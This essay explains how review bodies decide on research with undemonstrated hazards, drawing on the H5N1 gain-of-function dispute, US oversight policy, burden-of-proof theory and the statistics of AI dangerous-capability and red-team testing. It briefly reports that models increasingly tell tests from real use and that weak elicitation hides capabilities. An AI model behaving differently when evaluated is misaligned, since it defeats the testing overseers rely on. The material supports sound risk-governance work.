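# How review bodies settle disputes with researchers about hazards nobody has yet demonstrated

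## Hazards not yet demonstrated and the bodies that review them

Research that could harm people outside the laboratory usually has to pass review. A committee, agency or panel examines the project and approves, restricts, delays or stops it, or advises someone who can. This is routine for familiar dangers but much harder when the feared harm has never occurred and the scientists who want to do the work think it never will.

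The best-known case comes from influenza research. H5N1 avian influenza has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. When scientists produced versions that spread between mammals, a US advisory board feared that the published details could help somebody cause a pandemic, and other critics feared an accidental escape. *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015 by Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, responded to the fear of an accident by stating that more than a century of research on influenza viruses had produced no recorded release, accidental or intentional. Critics could accept this and still worry, because the viruses that concerned them had existed for only a few years.

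### What makes a hazard undemonstrated

An undemonstrated hazard is a harm that informed people think possible but that has never happened or been shown in an experiment. Requiring informed people to think it possible excludes dangers that are merely conceivable. US rules make a similar distinction. Under the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued in July, an experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if scientists in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

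A hazard can remain undemonstrated even when each step towards it is familiar. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the pathogens they work with, and influenza spreads. But nobody has recorded the whole sequence, in which a virus made more dangerous by an experiment infects a worker and then passes to the public. The nearest candidate is the Russian influenza epidemic of 1977, which some scientists attribute to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that laboratories at the time handled influenza with little containment. Direct proof also cannot be obtained, because it would be unethical to infect volunteers to find out whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among humans.

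Laboratory infection by itself is a known hazard, but its rate is uncertain. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, list accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and add that most such infections probably go unreported. Both sides also agree that H5N1 kills people, but they dispute how often. When Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in early 2015, about 60% of confirmed patients had died. Fouchier thinks the true fatality rate could be far lower because mild cases never reach a doctor, while Lipsitch and Inglesby see little evidence that large numbers of mild cases are missing.

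Better counting would narrow both of those uncertainties, but an undemonstrated hazard offers nothing to count yet. Reviewers have to reason from similar cases, such as other pathogens, laboratories or species, and much of the argument is about which cases are similar enough to be informative.

### The research and the tests under review

*Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken, 2022), a report for the US Congress, defines gain of function broadly as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often arise in nature, and scientists also induce them to learn how viruses evolve and to improve vaccines and surveillance. The disputed experiments are the much smaller group that could make a biological agent more dangerous to people, animals or plants. Researchers' intentions do not reliably identify these experiments. As Kuiken points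 out, an experiment can make a virus more transmissible even if nobody designed it to. A trait that looks stronger in the laboratory may also be no stronger outside it.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) tried to distinguish the worst cases in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They reserved the term "potential pandemic pathogen" for an agent that probably spreads well between humans, causes serious disease, meets no existing immunity in the population and differs genetically from anything in circulation.

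Dual-use research is research whose results could be used for good or bad purposes. Much of biology fits that description, so officials use the term "dual-use research of concern" for the part that needs oversight. In *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, testimony to a Senate committee, the former US science-policy official Wolinetz (2024) traces the concern to the anthrax attacks of 2001, after which people began to ask whether legitimate scientific papers might serve as blueprints for an attack. Laboratory containment can't prevent this danger, because it lies in the information.

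Containment matters for preventing laboratory accidents. Biosafety levels run from 1, for agents not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents that cause life-threatening disease and often have no treatment. Each level adds equipment, training and physical barriers. Fouchier's laboratory worked at an enhanced version of level 3. But a laboratory's barriers cannot protect people elsewhere who receive dangerous material from it. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrate this limit with three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless.

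Developers of artificial intelligence now face a comparable problem before they release a new model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks that stand in for parts of a harmful project, such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon, and judge how much help it could give. The developer then makes a go/no-go decision, choosing whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with added safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A reassuring result would not have settled the question either, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and testers can therefore miss a dangerous capability.

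### Who can forbid and who can only advise

A reviewer's power depends on what it controls, and the strongest control is legal. The US Federal Select Agent Program licenses the people and facilities that may hold any of nearly 70 listed pathogens and toxins, and anyone who works with them without approval risks fines and criminal penalties. Wolinetz calls it the only actual regulation in the American biosecurity system. The rest consists of policies, guidelines and conditions attached to funding.

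The institutional biosafety committee (IBC), run by the research institution itself, is the reviewer closest to the laboratory. It reviews biological work and sets the containment. Under the rules, some work cannot begin without its approval. IBCs grew out of guidelines on genetic engineering that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued in 1976. NIH is not a regulator and cannot enforce the guidelines as law, but institutions follow them strictly because they could lose federal funding. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy that would replace the guidelines, cover all biohazards and strengthen the committees.

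Funding agencies prohibit research by refusing to fund it. Under the United States Government's 2026 policy, they may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after a new independent panel has reviewed it and made a recommendation. The agency then decides whether to fund it. The prohibition does not cover privately funded work at an institution that takes no federal money, and the policy acknowledges that stopping such work would require new legislation.

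Advisory boards have no veto. The best known is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists and security experts from outside government, founded in 2005. It can recommend that a paper be published without its methods, but cannot require this. A journal can refuse to publish, but by then the experiment has been done. The 2026 policy only invites journals to consider stricter review of sensitive manuscripts.

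In AI, the people who examine a hazard mostly advise the company that owns the product. A developer's safety staff run the evaluations and report to the company's leadership. Outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can test a model and publish what they find, but they generally cannot block its release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how developers will manage such risks. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

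### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes between researchers and reviewers about a project concern facts, such as how many people catch H5N1 and recover unnoticed. A good survey of antibodies in blood samples could largely answer that question.

Disputes over probabilities can persist when both sides have read the same records. Fouchier began with US reports for 2004 to 2010, which recorded no laboratory infections with viruses in about 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions cut the risk at least tenfold, then reduced it further to account for vaccination, antiviral drugs, quarantine and the virus's weaker spread. He estimated that in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary. They preferred the record of one US institute's high-containment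 laboratories, where three known infections in 634,500 hours of work imply a risk of about 1% per 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

That last figure covers only infections, and not all the laboratories behind it had Fouchier's precautions, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing. But no observation could support a claim about 33 billion years. That number depends on assumptions, several of which nobody had measured, and it leaves out cases in which material leaves the laboratory by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby have the stronger argument, though they show only that the risk is larger than Fouchier estimated, not that it is large.

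People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about values. The 2026 policy rests on the judgement that for some research the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, and that nobody should do it anywhere. Microbiologists weigh these differently. Allen Segal of ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, July 2026). Segal counts a lost treatment as a harm, as well as an escaped virus. Experiments cannot determine how much weight each harm deserves.

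Finally, the parties may dispute whether the rules apply at all, a question that often decides the case. Under the 2026 policy, a project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome cannot receive federal money, while a project that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome can go to the panel. Both categories also require that the work could have serious consequences for society. The researcher makes the first classification and attests to it in writing. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the wording is too vague to show which studies the government will support, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

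Wolinetz recalls years of argument over the definition of dual-use research of concern, because every proposed definition either included too many harmless studies or missed risky ones. The agencies settled on a list of 15 agents and seven types of experiment. A fixed list is easy to apply, but it also meant that anyone working with an agent not on it could ignore the policy.

The remedy depends on the kind of dispute. New data can settle a question of fact. When the dispute is over a probability, an assessor with no stake in the project can at least test the assumptions behind it. A conflict of values needs somebody with the authority to choose on the public's behalf, which a panel of virologists does not obviously have. Commissioning another risk assessment will probably not end such a conflict. A dispute over scope needs a ruling on what the disputed terms mean. Real cases involve a mix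 of all four kinds of dispute.

### How to tell whether a procedure worked

Review bodies' procedures can be judged by four tests, one of which is whether they produce a decision in time to be useful. Under the 2026 policy, the new panel should report within 90 days where practicable, and within 30 for urgent cases. A long delay can end a project that nobody has rejected, or mean that the ruling comes too late to protect people from the experiment.

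Another test is whether later evidence supports the decision. This is easier to apply to approvals than to refusals, because an approved project produces results, and sometimes accidents, while a refused one may produce no evidence that could prove the reviewers wrong.

A procedure should also catch the cases it was meant to catch. A committee can handle every project it receives well and still miss an experiment it should have reviewed, because that experiment never reached it. To find these experiments, someone has to examine the projects that researchers declared harmless. The 2026 policy allows the panel to audit up to a quarter of those declarations each year.

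The remaining test is whether the losing side accepted the outcome, meaning that they complied and thought the process fair enough to use again, even if they still disagreed. Researchers who think a ruling arbitrary have reason to describe their next project so that it falls outside the rules, and critics who think a committee has been captured will take their case to the press or to legislators. The tests can also conflict, because a small group may reach a sound decision quickly and still persuade nobody.

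The absence of disaster is not one of the tests, although officials and researchers both cite it. Suppose a line of research, without oversight, carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year. A decade would pass without catastrophe about 99% of the time. If a review procedure cut the risk tenfold, the figure would be 99.9%. An observer therefore could not tell from ten quiet years whether the procedure had any effect. Careful investigators are equally cautious about their own negative results. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005*, a study of a small group of people who might have caught that virus at work, found no evidence of infection but concluded that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory remained unknown.

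## Burden of proof, standard of proof and the default outcome

A review body must decide what happens to a project even when the evidence leaves a risk unknown, and its rules largely determine that decision in advance. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it falls on either the researcher or the objector. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. The default outcome is what happens to the project if neither side meets the standard.

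In an ordinary civil trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence falls short. Review bodies can combine the burden, the standard and the default more freely. A committee might put the burden on researchers but accept a signed statement that the work is safe, which is a very low standard. Another might require critics to show a serious hazard but suspend the project for six months while they try. If the grant runs out during the suspension, the work stops even though the critics haven't proved anything.

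A body can also set different standards for approval and prohibition. For example, it might approve a project only if the researcher shows that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000, and ban it only if the objector shows that the chance is above 1 in 100. If neither can show this, the default outcome applies. Disputes about undemonstrated hazards will often end this way because there is so little evidence.

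American law has set opposite defaults for new drugs and industrial chemicals. A manufacturer needs Food and Drug Administration approval before it can sell a new drug, but the Environmental Protection Agency long had to prove that an industrial chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict it. Five years before Congress reformed the chemicals law, Sachs (2011) complained in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the country lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products. Sachs also pointed out that a default can be milder than a ban, such as a warning label or a limit on use.

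*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes the production burden, which is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default, from the persuasion burden, which is how convincing the evidence must be in the end. In Kaplow's model the default hardly matters, because the tribunal always has evidence that falls on one side of the threshold or the other. But a committee reviewing an experiment that nobody has done may have so little evidence that the default matters most.

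One traditional rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* links this rule to international courts. The rule doesn't help much in these disputes, because "this is safe" and "this is dangerous" are both claims.

### The break-even probability

The standard of proof ought to depend on what is at stake, and comparing expected values is the simplest way to work out how. Let B be the benefit of a project, L the loss if the feared harm occurs, and p the probability that it will. The expected loss is p × L, so the project is worth approving if

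B > p × L

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, B/L. Suppose a project would save 10 lives and a disaster would kill 10,000 people. The break-even probability is then 10/10,000, or 0.001. If p is 0.0005, the expected loss is 5 lives and the project should go ahead. B should include only the benefits that safer research could not deliver.

Comparing the two possible mistakes, as Kaplow does when analysing decisions about future conduct, gives the same threshold. Stopping a harmless project loses B, while stopping a harmful one avoids L but also loses B, for a net gain of L − B. Stopping is worthwhile when p(L − B) exceeds (1 − p)B, which simplifies to pL > B.

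So no single standard suits every project. Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should be much surer of somebody who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. The civil courts' standard, "more likely than not", would be right only for a project whose possible loss was exactly twice its benefit. In the example above, an objector held to that standard would have to show a probability of at least 0.5, which is 500 times the break-even figure. Kaplow notes that nobody would choose medical treatments this way. Doctors weigh the treatment's benefit to a patient who has the disease against its harm to one who does not.

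The formula's result depends on the estimates used. If the researchers put p at 0.0003, the expected loss is 3 lives and they should proceed. If the critics put it at 0.003, the expected loss is 30 lives and the researchers should not proceed. The two sides could also agree on 0.0003 but disagree about the size of the disaster. If it would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is again 30 lives and the researchers should not proceed.

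In the H5N1 dispute the estimates were much further apart than that. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by NIH, quotes Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate that a laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lowest figures give 200 expected deaths a year and the highest give 1.4 million. With Fouchier's figure of one outbreak in 33 billion years, even the highest death toll gives less than one expected death per decade.

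Selgelid works through an invented case in which the benefits are also large. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. The research might lead to better control measures, which would cut the expected toll of natural pandemics to 7 million. But accidents and misuse would add 2.66 million expected deaths, partly because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a worse virus that kills a billion people or more. The expected toll with the research is therefore 9.66 million, so it should go ahead under the expected-value rule. The answer would reverse if accidents and misuse were about 13% more likely than Selgelid supposes.

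Some people would oppose the research even if they trusted all the numbers. Selgelid compares the choice to a single bet on a die, in which five faces win $20,001 and the sixth loses $100,000. The average gain is 83 cents, but almost everybody would decline. This reluctance fits a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the H5N1 case, maximin rules out the research because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with it and 100 million without it. It would still rule out the research if the worst outcome were a thousand times less likely, which is hard to defend. Selgelid thinks reasonable people will differ about how much risk to accept and that in a democracy, policy should reflect the public's attitude to risk.

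### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Irreversibility affects the calculation partly through L. If doctors could contain an outbreak early and limit the loss to 1,000 lives, the break-even probability in the first example would rise from 0.001 to 0.01.

It also creates a reason to wait, because a committee can usually approve a postponed project later, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread. In the first example, with p at 0.0005, approving now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 lives. Suppose a year's study would reveal for certain whether the project would cause the disaster, but the delay would reduce the number of lives saved by one. The project would almost always turn out to be harmless and go ahead, saving 9 lives, and otherwise the committee would stop it. Waiting is therefore worth almost 9 lives, which is more than approving now, even though the project already passes the break-even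 test. To get that study, the committee should accept a delay that reduces the number of lives saved by up to about 5, half the benefit of the project.

The result depends heavily on how informative the study is. If the committee would learn nothing from it, the year's delay only reduces the value of the project from 5 to 4. Postponement can also have irreversible effects, since a natural pandemic may arrive before the research that would have helped to control it. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore say what evidence they expect and roughly when.

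### The precautionary principle

The best-known attempt to turn such concerns into a general rule is the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) reduces most versions to one sentence: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The disagreement is over what counts as a threat, how uncertain it may be, what action to take and how binding the requirement is.

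The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. In it, 172 countries agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify putting off cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone objects to this. It does not shift the burden of proof, and as Selgelid notes, it would not necessarily rule out risky gain-of-function research.

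The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. In 1998, scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, declared that threats to health or the environment call for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent should bear the burden. Sachs, who defends the strong form, would apply it only to serious threats.

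The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, its most prominent critic, accepts the weak form as a truism but rejects the strong form as "paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong form forbids genetically modified crops because they might harm people, but it also forbids refusing them because they might prevent a famine. Selgelid sees the same problem in gain-of-function research, which might cause a pandemic or help to control one. Sunstein suggests that people think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the dangers. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

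Sachs replies that the strong precautionary principle puts a default "hold" on an activity, which its proponent can lift. Legislators choose what the proponent must show. They could require evidence that the activity poses no substantial risk, or that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, the dangers of refusing the activity count in its favour. Sachs adds that many American licensing schemes, including drug approval, already work like this without causing paralysis.

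Sunstein has also proposed a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes above some threshold of likelihood. Selgelid reports the philosopher Steve Clarke's objection that both doing the research and not doing it might pass the threshold, in which case even this version would lead to contradictory conclusions. Clarke also asks what precaution adds if ordinary cost-benefit analysis already accounts for serious risks.

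Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle cannot choose between two possible catastrophes, and Sachs avoids this problem only by reintroducing a comparison of risks and benefits. That leaves the principle as a rule of procedure, which determines who must produce evidence and what happens until they do. Comparing risks and benefits settles neither question when much of the data is missing.

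### The case for putting the burden on the researcher

Supporters of this allocation argue that a pandemic could kill millions and nobody could undo it, so a mistaken approval would do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. One objection is that refusing the research might also lead to millions of deaths, as in Selgelid's example. Another is that high stakes justify a demanding standard of proof but don't show who should have to meet it. In practice, though, the burden and the standard are hard to separate. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* treats the burden as a way to give some mistakes more weight than others, and cites the philosopher Carl Cranor, among others, on versions of the principle that shift the burden. When evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden will usually lose, so putting it on the researcher makes mistaken approvals rarer and mistaken refusals more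 common.

The next premise is that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Selgelid discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Without that exception, the right would forbid driving, since drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. Selgelid prefers the view that imposing a risk becomes more acceptable as the people exposed to it share more fairly in the benefits. Pandemic research does poorly on that measure if, as the bioethicist Alta Charo argues, its benefits go mostly to people in richer countries. The driving example also helps the other side less than it seems to, because drivers have to pass a test first, even though they don't need every pedestrian's consent.

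Researchers also have better access to the facts about their laboratories, staff and plans. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's point that the proponent of an activity can best generate the information needed to judge it. Sachs adds that a company has little reason to investigate the dangers of its product if ignorance keeps it on the market. But researchers have a stake in the answer, and they lack the facts that matter most. No virologist knows whether a ferret-adapted virus would spread among people, or what a terrorist would do with a published method. Researchers' better access to information therefore supports giving them the burden of production, but it is no reason to trust their assessment of what they produce.

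A similar arrangement is appearing in artificial intelligence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes safety cases, in which a developer presents a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to release in a particular setting. It warns that safety cases suit mature technologies better than fast-changing ones, and that they may create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown risks. AI companies also mostly apply their own risk thresholds, often without a safety margin for errors in their tests, whereas in American aviation the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

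### The case for putting the burden on the objector

Researchers can bear the burden of proof without having to prove safety with certainty. The usual objection to giving them that burden is that nobody can prove a negative. Hathcock (2000), writing in *The Precautionary Principle* as an officer of a nutrition-industry association, calls it an "impossible demand" to establish the absence of harm without any uncertainty. The ethicists Søren Holm and John Harris, whose argument appears in *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, go further and maintain that no technology could advance if it had to be proved safe first. These are good arguments against requiring certainty. Under a lower standard, researchers in the first example would need to show only that p is below 0.001, though they may be unable to show even that, because a new line of research has a short safety record.

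Delaying or refusing research can also lead to deaths, and a committee can easily forget them because the people who would have lived are hard to identify. This concern is serious, but it assumes that the research has real benefits, and nobody checks that if only objectors have to prove their case. Critics of the H5N1 experiments doubted that manufacturers would make vaccines against a pandemic strain before one appeared, or that surveillance was good enough to detect one in time. The ethicist Nicholas Evans argues that such benefits depend on health systems and political will that many countries lack. The contractor that the US government hired to assess gain-of-function research said in 2015 that it would assess the benefits only qualitatively, because it lacked the data to quantify them.

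Researchers also fear that if objectors carry no burden of proof, anyone could block any project by imagining a disaster. Sandin and colleagues give the example of an invented food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 billion billion, which it would be absurd to ban. They would require some scientific evidence before precaution applies, and would ignore risks below a minimum probability. *The Idea of Precaution* includes a similar option, in which those who fear serious damage must show that their fear is plausible.

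The minimum probability at which a committee considers a hazard should fall as the possible loss grows. If a project would save 100 lives but might kill a billion people, the break-even probability is one in ten million. A committee that ignored hazards with a probability below one in a million could approve a project with an expected loss of several hundred lives.

Dividing the burden of proof answers most of these objections. The critic would first have to show that the hazard is plausible by describing how the harm could occur and giving some evidence for each step. The researcher would then have to show that the risk is acceptable and the benefits are real. This protects researchers from unsupported fears without requiring critics to prove a disaster before it happens. The remaining argument would be about how much evidence makes a hazard plausible.

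### Four model rules

Real procedures combine a few basic rules, two of which are easy to confuse. Under the first, the researcher must show safety, so a particular applicant has to produce the evidence or give up the project. Under the second, a committee treats something as hazardous until shown otherwise. This places a whole class of work under precautions from the start, and anyone, including a government laboratory, may supply the evidence that lifts them. The two rules often occur together. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* describes European schemes that require approval before sale, in which authorities consider a substance hazardous until proven otherwise and businesses have to produce the evidence.

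Selgelid's proposal is closest to a balance of risks and benefits. It grades research on eight dimensions, among them the importance of the question, the manageability of the risks, fairness and international acceptance, rather than listing conditions that a project must meet. Grading suits these qualities because few of them are simply present or absent. But a funder still has to approve or reject each project, and grades alone do not establish where the cutoff should be.

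The table applies each rule to the first example, where the break-even probability is 0.001. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any p from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the average estimate is 0.0005.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objector must show harm | The objector must show that p is above 0.001 | The work proceeds | Approval | Researchers gain from not looking for the hazard |
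| Researcher must show safety | The researcher must show that p is below 0.001 | The work does not start | Refusal | The necessary evidence may not exist, and useful work is lost |
| Balance of risks and benefits | Neither side has a special burden; the body compares its best estimates of B and p × L | The best estimates decide | Approval, because an expected loss of 5 is less than a benefit of 10 | A small change in a guess can reverse the decision |
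| Treat as hazardous until shown otherwise | Anyone may show that p is below 0.001 | Strict precautions or a hold stay in force | Work only under the precautions, or none during a hold | Temporary limits become permanent if nobody pays for the evidence |

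## What can be inferred when the harm has never happened

Whichever rule a review body follows, it needs some idea of how likely the harm is. With no past cases to count, reviewers can look at tests in which nothing went wrong, or they can estimate the probability of each step toward a disaster and multiply the results. Both methods usually rely on a substitute for the real event, such as testing ferrets instead of people or using exam questions in place of an attack.

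### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose testers set an AI model a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any p that would make such a clean run very unlikely, and the usual cutoff is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

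p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a model fails in all 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 1%. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 sets of trials that size would contain no successes. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

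The formula works equally well for animals and laboratories, and it came up in the H5N1 dispute. Fouchier argued that ferret-adapted H5N1 might be less deadly than people feared, partly because no ferret that caught it through the air had died. There were only six such ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that six survivors are compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. (The formula above gives 39%. They used a wider interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end.)

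Fouchier also noted that US laboratories had reported no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, and took the infection rate to be below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the upper bound should be 3 in 2,044. They also objected to the 2,044 figure because it included laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other biosafety levels. Nobody had published the number of laboratory-years for virus laboratories at biosafety level 3. If it were 400, the bound would be 3 in 400, or 0.75% a year, about 15 times Fouchier's figure.

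A success rate per attempt also differs from the probability of a catastrophe. If 1,000 people each try a task once with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But the task may be only a small part of carrying out an attack. If one success in 10,000 led to a real attack, those 1,000 attempts would lead to 0.0001 attacks on average. Reviewers therefore have to estimate the number of attempts and the difficulty of the remaining steps before they can compare the risk with the break-even probability.

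### How many trials are enough

Two papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers choose a threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and assume the model reaches it. They drop that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for it to be plausible, which in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe.

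If the testers allow no successes, they need 299 trials to show that the rate is below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, which deserves to pass, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in those trials and so failing the test. If the testers decide in advance to tolerate up to two successes, they need 628 trials, but their chance of clearing the same model, known as the test's statistical power, rises from about 74% to 97%.

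Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. After every trial, the testers compare how well rates of 0.1% and 1% explain the results so far. They stop when one rate explains the results 19 times better than the other, which keeps the chance of wrongly choosing either rate at about 5%. If every trial is clean, they can stop after 326 instead of 628. A single success would extend the test to about 580 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this approach needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

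Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a model is dangerous in ten ways and each test has a 5% chance of missing the danger, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will miss a danger. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to about 530 for each capability. When they applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

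Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that strict corrections can hide real risks. Their advice seems to be the opposite because the experiments they discuss start from the opposite assumption. These experiments compare people who have an AI model's help with people who don't, and the default assumption is that the model makes no difference. A stricter standard therefore makes it harder to conclude that the model is dangerous, whereas in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test it makes it harder to conclude that the model is safe.

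Vaccaro and colleagues want such experiments to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. They criticise existing studies by AI companies for having too few participants and lacking control groups. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may have been unable to detect one. They recommend that researchers who want to claim safety use an equivalence test, in which they must show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

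Kaur (2026) asks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how far a clean result should change someone's mind. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model's rate of harmful output is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If the model is tested on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and produces no harmful output, the reviewer should give the higher rate a probability of only about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

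Kaur looked at eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a 1% rate at the usual standard, but none can rule out 0.1%. The number of prompts required also rises with the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, would need 915 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 would take about 92,000.

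At some point, larger tests stop being practical. If the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts could not halve its odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured. For risks that might be this rare, Kaur thinks developers should say that clean tests cannot settle the matter and explain what other evidence they rely on.

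### When the bound is misleading

These numbers assume independent trials, but testers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each template produces 25 prompts and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates that the prompts carry only about 29% as much information as independent ones would. A run of 300 prompts without a failure would then support a bound of roughly 3% instead of 1%.

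The problem is worse if the tests miss the capability altogether. Suppose a model cannot do any of the ten tasks the testers wrote, but can do an eleventh that an attacker would need. Even if the model fails all three thousand trials on the ten tasks, its success rate at the eleventh could be anything. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real use. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

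A bound can also fail because the testers didn't get the model to perform at its best. Drawing out a model's full ability, through methods such as better instructions, access to tools or further training, is called elicitation. Suppose a skilled user could succeed on 5% of attempts, but the testers' weaker method succeeds on only 0.1%. The testers then have a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials. Their 1% bound would be correct for their own method but five times too low for the skilled user.

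Many researchers therefore treat test results as the minimum a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, points out that a success proves the capability exists, while real use may bring out much more. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model testers who estimate a model's danger by the highest level they detect. If the tests at some level are insensitive, the estimate is too low, and a model can cross a danger threshold some time before anyone notices.

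*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although it is hard to rule out that later modifications could make an AI system dangerous. A developer who argues that a model is incapable of serious harm should therefore leave a margin by showing that the model falls far short of the dangerous level.

Kaur recommends that testers apply their procedure to a reference model known to have the capability (a positive control) and record how often they detect it. They also need to know how often the procedure gives a false alarm. Suppose a red-team campaign detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and reports it in 10% of models that don't. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the capability is present to a ninth of what they were. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only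 a third.

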